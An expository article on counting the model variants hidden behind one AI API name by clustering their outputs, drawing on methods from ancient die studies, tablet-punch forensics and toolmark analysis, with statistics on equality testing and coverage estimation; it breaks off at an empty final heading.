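# Counting the model variants behind an AI service by clustering its outputs

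## What an API name covers and what counts as a separate variant

Companies that run large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more of it, sell access to them by name. A customer's software sends a text and a model name to an internet address and receives an answer, but the customer cannot see what produced it. Several different systems may answer under one name, by design, through a fault, or because a cheaper system saves the seller money. An outsider who wants to count them usually has only the answers as evidence.

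Numismatists work out from surviving coins how many engraved dies an ancient mint used, and forensic scientists infer from seized tablets which punches pressed them. The equivalent for an AI service would be to collect many unlabelled answers, cluster them by similarity, and count the clusters. The comparison is imperfect because a die leaves the same design on every coin, while a language model draws each answer at random. Counting models also requires first deciding what makes two models separate, which is much less clear than it is for dies, since each die is a distinct piece of metal.

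### Endpoints, tokens and temperature

An application programming interface (API) is a set of rules by which one program requests a service from another. An endpoint is an address where a program sends requests for a named model and receives answers.

An API name can refer to one fixed model or to whichever version is newest. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each Claude model ID refers to one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It also says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the weights can change, which occasionally alters behaviour in minor ways. Some older Claude names are aliases for the most recent dated version. Google offers both kinds of name for its Gemini models. A "stable" name usually keeps pointing to the same model, while a "latest" name switches to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email.

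OpenRouter, a gateway to models from dozens of providers, openly uses one name for many systems. OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, the gateway picks a provider at random for each request, with weights that depend on price, speed and reliability. Follow-up requests in a conversation stay with the same provider while its cache still holds the earlier text. Statisticians call the result a mixture, a distribution produced by choosing a source at random and then drawing an output from it. A system's routing share is the fraction of requests it answers.

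The second draw, the one inside the model, needs some explanation. A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. As Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues give it in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the probability of token i at temperature T is

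P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The serving software draws a token with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes the top token more likely, with probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, while raising it to 2 makes the probabilities more even, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, although in practice one model can return different texts even at temperature zero.

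The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. So for any prompt x, a model and its settings define a distribution P(y | x) over all possible answers y, and each answer the model returns is one draw from it. An auditor can learn about that distribution by sending the same prompt, called a probe, many times.

Some endpoints return log-probabilities along with text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates for a token. One reply therefore reveals part of a distribution that an auditor with only text would have to estimate from many repeated requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints then on OpenRouter. They got a valid answer from 710, and 164 of those (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. When the prompt "x" was sent repeatedly to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over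 two weeks, the log-probabilities still fluctuated around their averages, because other customers' requests share the hardware and successive requests may run on different machines.

Access to log-probabilities varies by company. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of covert model swaps, found in a March 2025 survey that OpenAI and DeepSeek reported them for the top 20 candidates, while Anthropic, Mistral and AWS Bedrock reported none. OpenAI's newer models offer less. According to an error message that a user posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, reasoning models do not support log-probabilities. Most of the GPT-5 series returned this error, though GPT-5.1 still gave some log-probabilities. Customers also have less control over temperature. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* notes that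 the available settings differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models, and a contributor to another forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, observed that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings. An auditor of a leading model should therefore expect to work from text alone, without being able to set the temperature.

### Three questions an auditor can ask

Most published work on auditing endpoints tests whether an endpoint matches a trusted reference or has changed, without counting the variants behind it.

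*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the usual way to compare an endpoint with a reference. The auditor draws prompts from a fixed collection and gathers N answers from a source of known identity, such as published weights running on the auditor's own machine. These answers are the reference sample, with distribution P. The auditor then gathers N answers from the endpoint, with distribution Q, and tests the null hypothesis that P = Q. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags an endpoint that matches the reference, and its power is the probability that it flags one that deviates. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question and states explicitly that answering it requires a certified reference model in the expected configuration. If a model's maker keeps its weights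 secret, an outsider can at best use the maker's own endpoint as the reference, and has to trust it.

Checking whether an endpoint has changed since last month doesn't need a separate reference, because the same calculation can compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues watch for changes in log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) later used only output tokens to look for changes, on 131 endpoints. An alarm from the log-probability method does not show whether the provider updated the model or only its infrastructure. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because any systematic change can disrupt a customer's application or a researcher's experiment.

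The counting question asks how many variants answer now. If K of them share the traffic on a prompt, with routing shares w₁ to w_K, the endpoint's distribution is

Q(y | x) = w₁P₁(y | x) + … + w_K P_K(y | x)

and the auditor wants K. Cai and colleagues write down the case K = 2, in which a provider sends some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. No reference sample appears in the equation. A customer who has never met the genuine model can still ask for K.

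None of the three answers determines the others. An endpoint that sends every request to a cheap substitute fails the comparison with a reference but has only one variant. A gateway that splits traffic between two honest hosts in constant shares has two variants but shows no change from month to month. A provider that replaces its model overnight has one variant before the switch and one after, but an auditor who pools outputs from before and after will see a mixture of two. A count is also weaker evidence against a provider than a failed comparison, because finding two variants (K = 2) does not show which, if either, is the advertised model.

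### What can differ behind one name

The served system is everything that determines the answer: the weights, their numerical precision, hidden instructions, filters, sampling settings, software and hardware. Two served systems under the same name are separate variants if their distributions of answers differ. This definition is deliberately strict, so it includes differences that few customers would describe as a different model.

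A model with different weights clearly counts as a separate variant, and customers who paid for a large model but got a smaller one would say they got a different model. When a provider substitutes a smaller model from the same family, or another company's model, the distribution of outputs changes a lot. Gao and colleagues compared 13 models on short continuations of Wikipedia passages, and their test told different models apart in every trial except within the Llama family, Meta's series of freely downloadable models. Even there, it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time.

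Fine-tuning, which is further training of finished weights on a small set of examples, moves the distribution less, but the change extends well beyond the subject of the training. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on computer code and then tested it on Wikipedia text. After a single pass over the training data, or 42 small steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. Using log-probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues could detect as little as one step. Whether customers would call the result another model probably depends on what the training was for. Teaching the model to recommend a sponsor's products sounds like more than an update, unlike closing a loophole that let users extract forbidden answers.

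Custom and measurement differ most on precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Providers commonly use 16 bits. Using 8 or 4 instead, which engineers call quantization, saves memory and money but rounds the weights, so the distribution shifts a little. Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against a set of quantized and watermarked models (watermarking plants a statistical mark in the text), using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It was much less successful at separating 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers per version to tell 8-bit from original weights. Accuracy stayed around 50%, the level of chance, whereas the same kind of classifier reaches about 98% on entirely different models. These results are compatible with Gao's because a classifier judges one text at a time, while Gao's test compares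 whole samples. Another of Cai's results is harder to reconcile with Gao's. On smaller models, the same kind of test that Gao used had less than 20% power against quantization, even when the quantized version gave every answer. Quantization does seem to change the distribution, but by an amount that depends on the model and can be too small for a modest sample to reveal.

A hidden system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places ahead of the customer's text, can change a model's tone, opinions, refusals and response length all at once without changing its weights. Chauvin and colleagues point to three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Users of those versions had little reason to care that the weights were the same.

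Unlike everything above, filters may have no effect on most prompts. A separate classifier reads the request or the answer and blocks it, or hands the request to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* discloses that when safety classifiers flag a request as potentially risky offensive cybersecurity work, Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 may fall back to the older Opus 4.8. The routing shares in the equation then depend on the prompt x. Probes about gardening would reveal one variant, while probes about software exploits might reveal two. A customer would be right to speak of another model here, at least for the flagged requests.

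Sampling defaults apply when the customer sets nothing or when an endpoint ignores the customer's settings. They include the temperature, cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, and penalties that lower the score of tokens already in the text. Changing any of these can change the output distribution on almost every prompt. I doubt anyone would call the result a different model, since many customers adjust the same settings themselves.

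The software and hardware that run the weights can also affect a model's answers, as Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) show in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They ran five open-weight models through five popular inference engines, the programs that execute a trained model, and through a standard reference implementation. They kept the weights, prompts, precision and graphics card the same and set the temperature to zero. On a set of school mathematics problems, one small reasoning model scored 78.5% under the reference implementation and 61.9% under the engine Ollama, a spread of 16.6 percentage points, and the two disagreed on 27% of the answers. Most other spreads were far smaller, often under one point on the same problems. Pape and colleagues trace the divergence partly to small numerical errors that build up and partly to the engines' own defaults for processing the model's token scores,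 so some of the apparent software difference comes from sampling settings. The differences between engines persisted on a second type of graphics card, at up to 17.2 points, which suggests that hardware matters less than software.

### Three hard cases for the definition

The same weights at 16-bit and 4-bit precision are two variants under the strict definition, but the industry customarily treats them as two grades of one model. OpenRouter, for example, lists precisions from 4 to 32 bits under a single model name, lets customers filter by precision, and warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts.

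A system prompt added by the provider can be easier to detect than a change of precision, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for partial substitution, in which a provider answers only some requests with a model other than the advertised one, and also tests the audit on real endpoints. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. Endpoints that served 4-bit weights without such a prompt nearly always passed when the answers were short.

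The third case is two checkpoints, saved states of the weights from different moments in training, whose answers no practical test can tell apart. The definition counts them as one variant if their answer distributions are exactly equal on every prompt, however many files the provider stores, and as two if the distributions differ at all. The number of draws needed to detect a difference grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Telling a 50% chance of some answer from a 51% chance, with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, takes roughly 39,000 draws from each system. Telling 50% from 50.1% takes nearly four million. Real updates can be this slight. Chauvin and colleagues found that one step of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, moved the weights of a small model about one three-thousandth as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the detection methods they compared performed poorly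 on this change.

Now imagine a name behind which four served systems share the traffic. System A runs the original weights at 16 bits, B runs them at 4 bits, C runs them at 16 bits with a hidden prompt, and D runs a later checkpoint that no practical test separates from A. Suppose also that a test can recognise B from long answers but not from short ones. The correct count depends on the rule for treating two systems as one:

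| Two systems count as one if they have | Resulting groups | Count |
|---|---|---|
| the same complete configuration | A / B / C / D | 4 |
| the same checkpoint | A, B, C / D | 2 |
| long answers that the test cannot separate | A, D / B / C | 3 |
| short answers that the test cannot separate | A, B, D / C | 2 |

All of these counts are valid. Two of them give the same number but group the systems differently, so a provider's internal records and an outsider's clustering could both show two variants without identifying the same two.

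### Honest providers differ from one another

A difference in outputs can be real without mattering to anyone. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked one model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differed in little more than the dots after the initials. After 168,700 repetitions of each, the share of "yes" answers was about 87% for one wording and 95% for the other. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the two shares are equal with near certainty, even though most English speakers would consider the two wordings the same question.

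Their solution is to replace the single null hypothesis with a set, called a composite null. The auditor lists versions that should count as equivalent, estimates the share of "yes" answers for each, and measures how far the new case is from the nearest one. The test rejects only if that distance is too large.

For endpoints, the composite null is the hypothesis that the endpoint is honest under any one of many legitimate configurations. Mei and colleagues argue that an audit needs this null because honest providers choose different temperatures, cut-offs, penalties, default system prompts and engines, usually without documenting them. They also show that omitting legitimate configurations from the null can cause false alarms. The developer of one of their test models penalizes repeated tokens at its own endpoint, which is presumably genuine. When the null omitted such penalties, their audit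 flagged that endpoint in 27% of trials with short answers. Including them reduced the figure to 3.5%.

Each configuration that the auditor agrees to tolerate lowers the test's power to detect a substitute, because the substitute has one more honest system it could resemble. Acharyya and colleagues note the same effect in their own procedure. With a fixed number of answers per version, comparing a new case against more versions makes it more likely that one of the estimates lands near it by chance.

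There is no agreed list of the changes an audit should tolerate. Fang, Feng and colleagues, in *KBF* (2026), include changes to system prompts, decoding settings and serving software. Mei and colleagues include a default system prompt and some reduced-precision weights, but when they measured false alarms on plainly honest endpoints, they excluded those that serve 4-bit weights or add their own prompt. Both decisions are defensible, but they imply slightly different limits on what to tolerate.

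An auditor who counts variants faces the same choice. With no tolerance, a gateway that spreads requests over a dozen honest hosts could be counted as having a dozen variants, and the count would mostly reflect differences in the hosts' default settings. With a composite null, the auditor merges all systems that could be legitimate ways of serving one model, then counts the resulting groups.

Merging variants by resemblance alone is also complicated because two variants can each closely resemble a third without closely resembling each other. A provider might fine-tune a model by one small step each day and keep every version in service. Each version would be indistinguishable from its neighbours, but the oldest and newest would be plainly different. The auditor would count one variant by linking neighbours into a chain, or several by requiring all members of a group to resemble one another.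 More data would not settle which count to use, so the auditor has to choose a grouping rule as well as a similarity threshold.

The choice of measurement partly determines what counts as a separate variant. Gao and colleagues point out that a test can detect only differences in the features it compares. If the only feature is whether an answer is correct, two different models with equal accuracy look identical. If the feature is the exact text, any difference could in principle show up, but answers in a small sample hardly ever repeat, so differences are hard to detect. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a paper on auditing long conversations, recommends using scores from classifiers that recognise a model's writing to check which model is being served. It reserves likelihoods, which respond to finer details of the serving setup, for cases where the contract specifies the exact configuration.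 By the same reasoning, an auditor who clusters answers by likelihood should report the result as a number of configurations and be cautious about calling it a number of models.

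## How dies, punches and tools are counted from the objects they mark

Forensic scientists who examine illicit tablets also have to choose what to count, because a seizure holds evidence about punches, presses and makers, and the number of each can differ. The methods of tablet examiners, numismatists and toolmark examiners are useful to an auditor of AI services, even though a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. They are useful because in several cases researchers knew or later learned the true number of sources and could measure the error in the count.

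### Punch marks on tablets

Humphreys (1984), in *The work of the Drugs Intelligence Laboratory, Home Office Forensic Science Service*, explains how British government scientists linked seized tablets to the machines that pressed them. A tablet press squeezes powder between two punches inside a die, which here means the cavity that holds the powder. A single-punch press has one die and one pair of punches and makes one tablet at a time. A multi-punch press carries from 16 to more than 60 dies, each with its own pair of punches, on a revolving turret. Makers harden the punches, but dropping or misaligning one can still nick its face, and it then leaves the same small flaw on every tablet it presses. The flaws appear mostly in bevelled edges and score lines, because the parts of the punch that form them stick out and get hit most often. Examiners look for the flaws under a side-lit, low-power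 microscope, much as they compare bullets.

Humphreys infers a single-punch press if every tablet in a batch has the same mark, and a multi-punch press if several different marks recur. Police can also infer from a multi-punch press that the source could make tablets quickly.

This identifies a type of machine but gives only a rough idea of the number of punches. An undamaged punch leaves no recognisable mark, so the number of distinct marks is a minimum. Several single-punch presses supplying one batch could also produce several recurring marks. Counting the sources takes a much larger sample than showing that there is more than one. Suppose a press has 16 pairs of punches, each pair with its own flaw, and all of them make equal numbers of tablets. Three tablets picked at random would all come from the same pair only once in 256 tries, so even a few matching tablets are good evidence against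 such a press. Finding all 16 marks would take about 54 tablets on average, and finding all the marks of a 60-pair press would take about 280.

Even a correct count of the punches would not give the number of makers. In 1974 and 1975, three kinds of pale blue amphetamine tablet were common on the British market. They differed in size and shape, so different punches must have pressed them. But all three contained the same seven ingredients besides amphetamine, including a barbiturate, corn starch and the dye indigo carmine. The laboratory concluded that one manufacturer had made all of them, and Humphreys reports that this later proved correct. Conversely, blocks of cannabis resin with the same brand mark can differ completely in their chemistry, because the mark identifies the organisation that produced or traded the resin and gives little information about the batch. The kind of source that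 the clusters correspond to, such as a punch, a manufacturer or a batch, therefore depends on which features the examiner compares.

### Sorting Nero's coins by die

A die is an engraved stamp that marks one side of a coin. Almost no ancient dies survive, but historians want to know how many a mint used because the number indicates how much coinage it produced. Working out the number of dies by hand means comparing every coin with every other, which for n coins is n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

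Heinecke, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Statistical Learning for Die Analysis in Ancient Numismatics*, automated most of this work for silver denarii that Rome struck between 64 and 66 CE, just after the emperor Nero reduced their weight and silver content. They gathered 1,434 images of the obverse, the side with the portrait, which gives just over a million pairs to compare.

Their program first turns each image grey, smooths out noise and strengthens the contrast. It then chooses 300 keypoints, which are places on the design such as a lock of hair or the edge of a letter. It picks them one at a time, always taking the spot that the earlier points give the least information about, which spreads the keypoints over the whole design.

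Next, the program takes each pair of images and matches keypoints that have similar surroundings. It discards matches that would fit only if one image were badly distorted. Two numbers remain: m, the number of surviving matches, and p, the total distance between the matched points after the program has shifted and turned one set to fit the other as closely as possible. The dissimilarity of the two images is

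d = 1/m + log p

with both terms rescaled to the same range. Two images with few matching points, or with points that line up poorly, get a large d.

The last step turns the million dissimilarities into clusters, using a model that Natarajan, De Iorio and colleagues (2023), in *Cohesion and Repulsion in Bayesian Distance Clustering*, developed for this kind of problem. It scores any proposed grouping of the coins by multiplying two products:

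score = ∏ f(dᵢⱼ) over pairs in the same cluster × ∏ g(dᵢⱼ) over pairs in different clusters

The function f is a probability density for distances between coins of the same die. The function g is the density for coins of different dies, and it falls to zero as the distance does. A grouping scores poorly if it merges two dies, because f makes long distances within a cluster unlikely, or if it splits one die, because g makes short distances between clusters unlikely. The algorithm combines this score with a prior expectation about cluster sizes, here about five images per die, and searches for probable groupings. The number of clusters doesn't have to be set in advance because the search determines it.

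Heinecke and colleagues then checked the result by eye and counted 297 dies. They compared the program's clusters with the checked dies using normalized mutual information, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. The score for the obverses was 0.959.

That figure is flattering, because this measure can give a high score to a poor clustering when there are many small clusters. Putting every image in its own cluster, and so counting 1,434 dies, would score about 0.89 if each die had the same number of images, and somewhat less if the numbers were uneven. The adjusted Rand index, which would give that useless answer a zero, was 0.83, and it fell to 0.73 when the researchers removed duplicate photographs of the same coin.

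The experts' corrections give a better idea of the error in the count. The experts first split every cluster that mixed coins from different dies, which left 505 pure clusters. They then compared one good coin from each cluster with the others and merged the clusters that came from the same die, which left 297. Counting each pure cluster as a separate die would have overstated the number of dies by 70%. The program still saved a great deal of labour, since the merging took at most 84,000 comparisons.

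The program makes mistakes because some pairs of coins from the same die are further apart than some pairs from different dies, although same-die pairs are clearly closer on average. One cause is wear, which removes the fine details that the matching needs. A worn coin may look unlike a fresh coin from the same die and end up in a separate cluster, which raises the count. Dies also wore out with use. One of Nero's dies cracked, which left a line in front of the emperor's forehead on its later coins only.

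A shared engraver has the opposite effect. Two dies by the same hand can agree in details as small as the position of the ribbon on the wreath, and differ only in a few locks of hair or the placing of letters. The program may then merge them, which lowers the count. Wear makes this worse by removing the few details that differ. When Heinecke and colleagues left out the most worn coins, the average rate of false mergers fell from 0.107 to 0.019. But the program also kept a smaller share of each die's images together, 0.712 instead of 0.795, so using better coins did not solve the splitting. Leaving out the worn coins also removed 28 of the 297 dies, which survived only on those coins.

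Natarajan and colleagues ran their clustering model on a smaller set of 81 Neronian coins, in which an expert had found ten dies. Their model gave a count of 17, two standard Bayesian models each gave seven, and k-means, a simpler method, used 12. Natarajan and colleagues' model grouped the coins best by all four measures of agreement in the comparison, although its count was the furthest off. Wrongly separating one coin from others struck by the same die barely changes the quality of a grouping but adds a die to the count. The researchers also warn that their model understates its uncertainty because it treats all 3,240 distances between pairs of coins as independent evidence.

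*Scalable Bayesian Clustering for Integrative Analysis of Multi-View Data* (Gianella, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) shows this kind of overconfidence in estimates for 521 "Rising Sun" coins, which mints in present-day Myanmar made between the fourth and ninth centuries. Four related Bayesian models estimated 395, 405, 426 and 435 obverse clusters, each with a standard deviation below three. These totals understate the disagreement, because a preliminary filter had already classified 284 coins as the only ones from their dies. The models sorted just the remaining 237, into between 111 and 151 clusters. Two simpler algorithms that were told to form 398 clusters, a plausible total, still agreed poorly with the expert's grouping, with adjusted Rand indices of 0.24 on the obverses.

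The coins in that study's largest cluster, about 13% of the total, had been cast in a mould rather than struck with a die, which was not obvious from looking at them. They did belong together, but the clustering could not show what kind of source they shared.

### Marks from known tools

Nobody has an independent record of how many dies struck the Neronian coins. Experts arrived at the figure of 297 by starting from the computer's clusters, so their count, though careful, could share some of the program's mistakes. In *An algorithm for forensic toolmark comparisons*, Cuellar, Gao and Hofmann (2024) avoided this problem by making their own marks.

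Cuellar and colleagues used 20 small flat-head screwdrivers that a factory had produced one after another. Such tools are hard to tell apart because they may share flaws from the same grinding machine. The factory grinds the two sides of each tip separately, so the researchers treated each side as a separate source, giving 40 sources. A mechanical rig dragged each side across a lead plate eight times at the same angle, which made 320 marks. The researchers scanned the marks in three dimensions and took a height profile across each one. To compare two profiles, a program slid one along the other to find where they correlated best, then rescaled that correlation to run from 0 to 1.

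They then clustered the marks without using any information about which tool had made them. The algorithm needs the number of clusters set in advance, so they tried many and kept the one with the best score on a standard measure of separation. That was 49, over a fifth more than the true number, 40. The score had levelled off after 40, so 40 and 49 clusters separated the marks about equally well. The overcount occurred even though conditions were far better than at any crime scene, with new tools, a soft metal and a machine making the marks instead of a hand.

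Two smaller experiments went better. Each used three screwdrivers, which gave six sources. In one, the researchers varied the angle from 60 to 80 degrees, and in the other they both pushed and pulled the tool. The algorithm found six clusters each time, so the changes in handling did not create false sources. Wider changes might, because in earlier research that Cuellar and colleagues review, with angles from 30 to 85 degrees, marks that one tool had made at different angles could not be distinguished from marks made by different tools.

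Because the researchers made eight marks with each known source, they could also measure error rates. Eight marks form 28 pairs, so the 40 sources gave 1,120 pairs known to match, and the other 49,920 pairs were known not to. Cuellar and colleagues plotted the similarity scores of both kinds and set the threshold where the two curves crossed, at 0.67. They set it using the odd-numbered screwdrivers and tested it on the even-numbered ones, then did the reverse. The threshold correctly classified 98% of the matching pairs and 96% of the others.

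Calculating either percentage required marks of known origin. Similarly, an auditor of an AI endpoint can state an error rate for a clustering method only after testing it on repeated answers from systems whose identity is certain.

Shorter profiles also produced more false matches. When the researchers shortened one profile to about 1.5 mm, one in ten non-matching pairs passed as a match, and at just under 1 mm, half did. Short answers limited Mei and colleagues' endpoint audit in the same way.

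### From pairs to clusters

Forensic statisticians comparing two marks of unknown origin face the common-source question, which is whether the same unknown tool made both marks or two different tools did. Deciding whether a particular screwdriver made a mark is a different problem, because an examiner who has the screwdriver can make as many test marks as needed. Comparing an AI endpoint with a reference sample resembles the screwdriver case, while an auditor with two batches of answers and no reference faces the common-source question. Examiners may give the answer as a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better one explanation accounts for the observed similarity than the other.

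Judgments about pairs of marks must be combined to get a count of sources. The simplest method links any two marks whose similarity passes the threshold and counts each connected set of marks as one source. With this method, a single false link merges two sources into one.

If the measured rates applied to every pair, the test would correctly link about 1,100 pairs among the 320 screwdriver marks and falsely link about 2,000, because non-matching pairs are so much more numerous. Unless the false links were concentrated among a few sources, they would join all 40 into one cluster, even though each comparison was at least 96% reliable. Counting this way requires either a much lower rate of false matches or a rule that joins two groups only when most of their members match.

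A better measure of similarity can reduce false matches enough. In *A High-Accuracy SSIM-based Scoring System for Coin Die Link Identification*, Labedan, Berezin and colleagues (2025) worked with eight sets of Roman coins from a hoard in south-western France. The sets contained 329 coins and 8,368 possible pairs, only 38 of which experts had identified as sharing a die. They used keypoints only to align the images, then compared brightness, contrast and pattern across the entire surface of the coins, including details that a keypoint method discards.

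The researchers clustered each set by finding the best threshold for each of the other seven, applying the highest of these, and connecting coins as described above. This recovered 35 of the 38 links with no false ones. The same procedure produced many false links when the distance was based on keypoints alone. The conditions were favourable, however, because one team had photographed the whole hoard and the researchers had dropped 72 coins lit from the wrong side.

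Labedan and colleagues also tried Natarajan's clustering model on the same distances, and it merged coins wrongly. In the largest set, with 81 coins and three true links, fewer than one in a hundred of the links it proposed were correct. The same model had overcounted Nero's dies, splitting ten into 17 clusters. The poor result surprised the researchers, since the model was designed for data with many tiny clusters. A likely reason is that hardly any of these coins share a die, so the model has very few examples of short distances. A clustering method that has worked on one collection needs testing again on the next.

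### Dies missing from the sample

Even perfect sorting counts only the dies that left a coin in the sample. To judge how much is missing, numismatists estimate the sample's coverage, which is the share of the whole coinage that came from the dies they have seen. In general terms, Esty (1982), in *Confidence Intervals for the Coverage of Low Coverage Samples*, defines it as the sum of the probabilities of the observed classes. The usual estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, needs just two numbers:

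coverage ≈ 1 − f₁/n

Here n is the number of coins and f₁ is the number of singletons, which are dies that appear on exactly one coin. With 100 coins and 12 singletons, the estimated coverage is 1 − 12/100 = 0.88. The dies in the sample struck about 88% of the coinage, and the next coin found has about a 12% chance of showing a new die.

The formula works because any coin in the sample could have been the last one found. If it is the only coin from its die, it would have looked like a new die at that moment. Twelve of the 100 coins fit this description, so a last coin is new about 12% of the time. In symbols, if die i struck a share pᵢ of all the coins, the expected value of f₁/n is

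Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is exactly the average share of the coinage that a sample of n − 1 coins would miss.

Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993), citing Esty, note in *Estimating the Number of Species* that the estimate does not require all dies to have struck equal numbers of coins. It does require each coin to be an independent random draw from the same coinage, and it assumes that the sorting is correct. Both conditions fail easily. The 1,434 obverse images in the Nero study show only 1,135 different coins, because dealers photograph a coin again each time they sell it. Counting the duplicates as separate finds would turn singletons into pairs and make the coverage look too high. An auditor would make the same mistake by treating follow-up requests as independent draws when OpenRouter keeps them with one provider.

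Sorting errors have the opposite effect. Suppose the 100 coins came from 40 dies, but five worn coins were not matched to the others from their dies. If each of those dies still had at least two coins left, there would seem to be 45 dies and 17 singletons. The estimated coverage would drop to 0.83, which would raise the estimated number of missing dies as well.

Coverage does not by itself give the total number of dies, because that depends on how evenly they shared the work. If all dies struck equal numbers of coins, the estimate is the number of dies seen divided by the coverage, or 40/0.88 ≈ 45 in the example. Real dies were far from equal, since some broke early and others lasted for years. Warren Esty's later geometric model assumes that short-lived dies were the most common, and it leads to

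total dies ≈ (dies seen + f₁) / coverage

which gives (40 + 12)/0.88 ≈ 59. Both answers fit the sample reasonably well. With 45 equal dies, 100 coins would show about 40 dies and 11 singletons on average, while 59 dies of the geometric kind would show about 37 and 14. The difference between 45 and 59 therefore comes mostly from the assumption.

Numismatists now use the geometric version routinely. Numishare's *Esty's die calculations and frequency visualizations added to CRRO* (2022) announced that an online catalogue of Roman Republican coins calculates it automatically. But numismatists still disagree about which model is right. According to SILVER's *Methodological Issues*, a guide from a database of ancient coin production, researchers have recently favoured a mixture in which some dies failed almost at once and the rest lasted a more typical time. The guide describes the various formulas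 as safe when a sample has at least three coins for each die seen, and advises against using them below 1.5. Nero's denarii meet the threshold for safe use, with 3.8 coins per die. The Rising Sun coins have only about 1.3, and 73% of them are singletons, which implies a coverage of roughly 27%.

A few Roman issues allow a direct test, because the mint numbered the dies and the highest numeral gives the original total. Sharpless's *Sequential Die Marks in the Roman Republican Coinage* compares estimates from Esty's formulas with the numerals for 18 sets of dies, all with an estimated coverage above 96%. The table lists three of the sets by catalogue number.

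| Issue | Estimated coverage | Dies seen | Estimated dies (95% interval) | Highest numeral known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 378/1, reverse | 99.5% | 141 | 150 (147–153) | 151 |
| 392/1b, reverse | 96.5% | 106 | 136 (130–142) | 120 |
| 361/1, reverse | 98.4% | 412 | 475 (466–484) | 519 |

The highest numeral fell inside the 95% interval in only six of the 18 cases. The estimate was somewhat too high in eight cases and too low in four. Sharpless still regards the estimates as fairly accurate, and the formula may not explain every miss. Engravers sometimes used a numeral twice, so the true number of dies can exceed the highest numeral. Collectors and researchers also hunt for missing numerals, so the samples are far from random and contain fewer singletons than random samples would. Even so, this many misses suggests that the intervals are too narrow for samples collected this way.

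In issue 361/1, the dies already seen account for an estimated 98% of the coins, yet about a fifth of the dies have not been seen. Bunge and Fitzpatrick explain that no formula can rule this out, because a sample may miss a large number of very small classes however many classes it contains. An auditor in the same position could say that the known variants answer about 98% of an endpoint's requests, but not how many other variants answer the remaining 2%.

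## Why several models can look like one, and one like several

Clustering an endpoint's answers can undercount the models behind it, because two models can return the same sentence, or overcount them, because one model can return two sentences with nothing in common. If a gateway routes each request independently, no method can recover the number of variants from single answers without assumptions about what one model's answers look like.

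### Where the comparison with coins fails

| In a die study | In an endpoint audit | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Die | Served system | A die leaves one design, but a served system can return a vast number of texts |
| Coin | Answer | A numismatist can examine a coin again, but repeating a prompt gives a new answer |
| Wear | Randomness in sampling | Wear removes part of a design that was once complete, but no original text lies behind a sampled answer |
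| Hoard | Answers collected so far | A numismatist works with what has survived, but an auditor can order more answers to chosen prompts |

A model can return almost any text, so most of the evidence about its identity lies in how often it returns each one. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) gives an extreme example with two imaginary models that write only the letter x, repeated any number of times. Both can produce every length, but their formulas imply that one produces an odd length half the time and the other five times in six. The paper proves that no algorithm is certain to tell the two apart, even with unlimited strings. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the order of the strings, and so can list each length once and hide the frequencies. An auditor who samples an endpoint directly does see the frequencies,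 and about 20 strings would usually be enough to tell these two models apart, though one would not.

A numismatist who doubts a match can examine the same coin again under better light, but an auditor who repeats a prompt gets a new answer, possibly from a different variant. If the two answers differ, the cause may be the routing or only the sampling. The auditor also can't set aside the worst answers the way Heinecke's team set aside the most worn coins to reduce false mergers, because no answer is a damaged copy of a better one.

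An auditor can choose prompts that leave a model almost undecided between two tokens, which is where small differences between systems show most clearly. If there are only two candidates, their probabilities depend on the gap between their scores. At temperature 1, raising one token's score by 0.2 raises its probability from 50% to 55%, but from 99% to only 99.2%. *FLIPS* (2026) describes a way to use this effect to identify deployed models. The method asks a model for a random-looking sequence of two given tokens, which the model can produce well only if it gives both nearly equal probability. The small biases that remain are probably arbitrary, and they differ from one deployment to another.

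### Two biased models and one fair one

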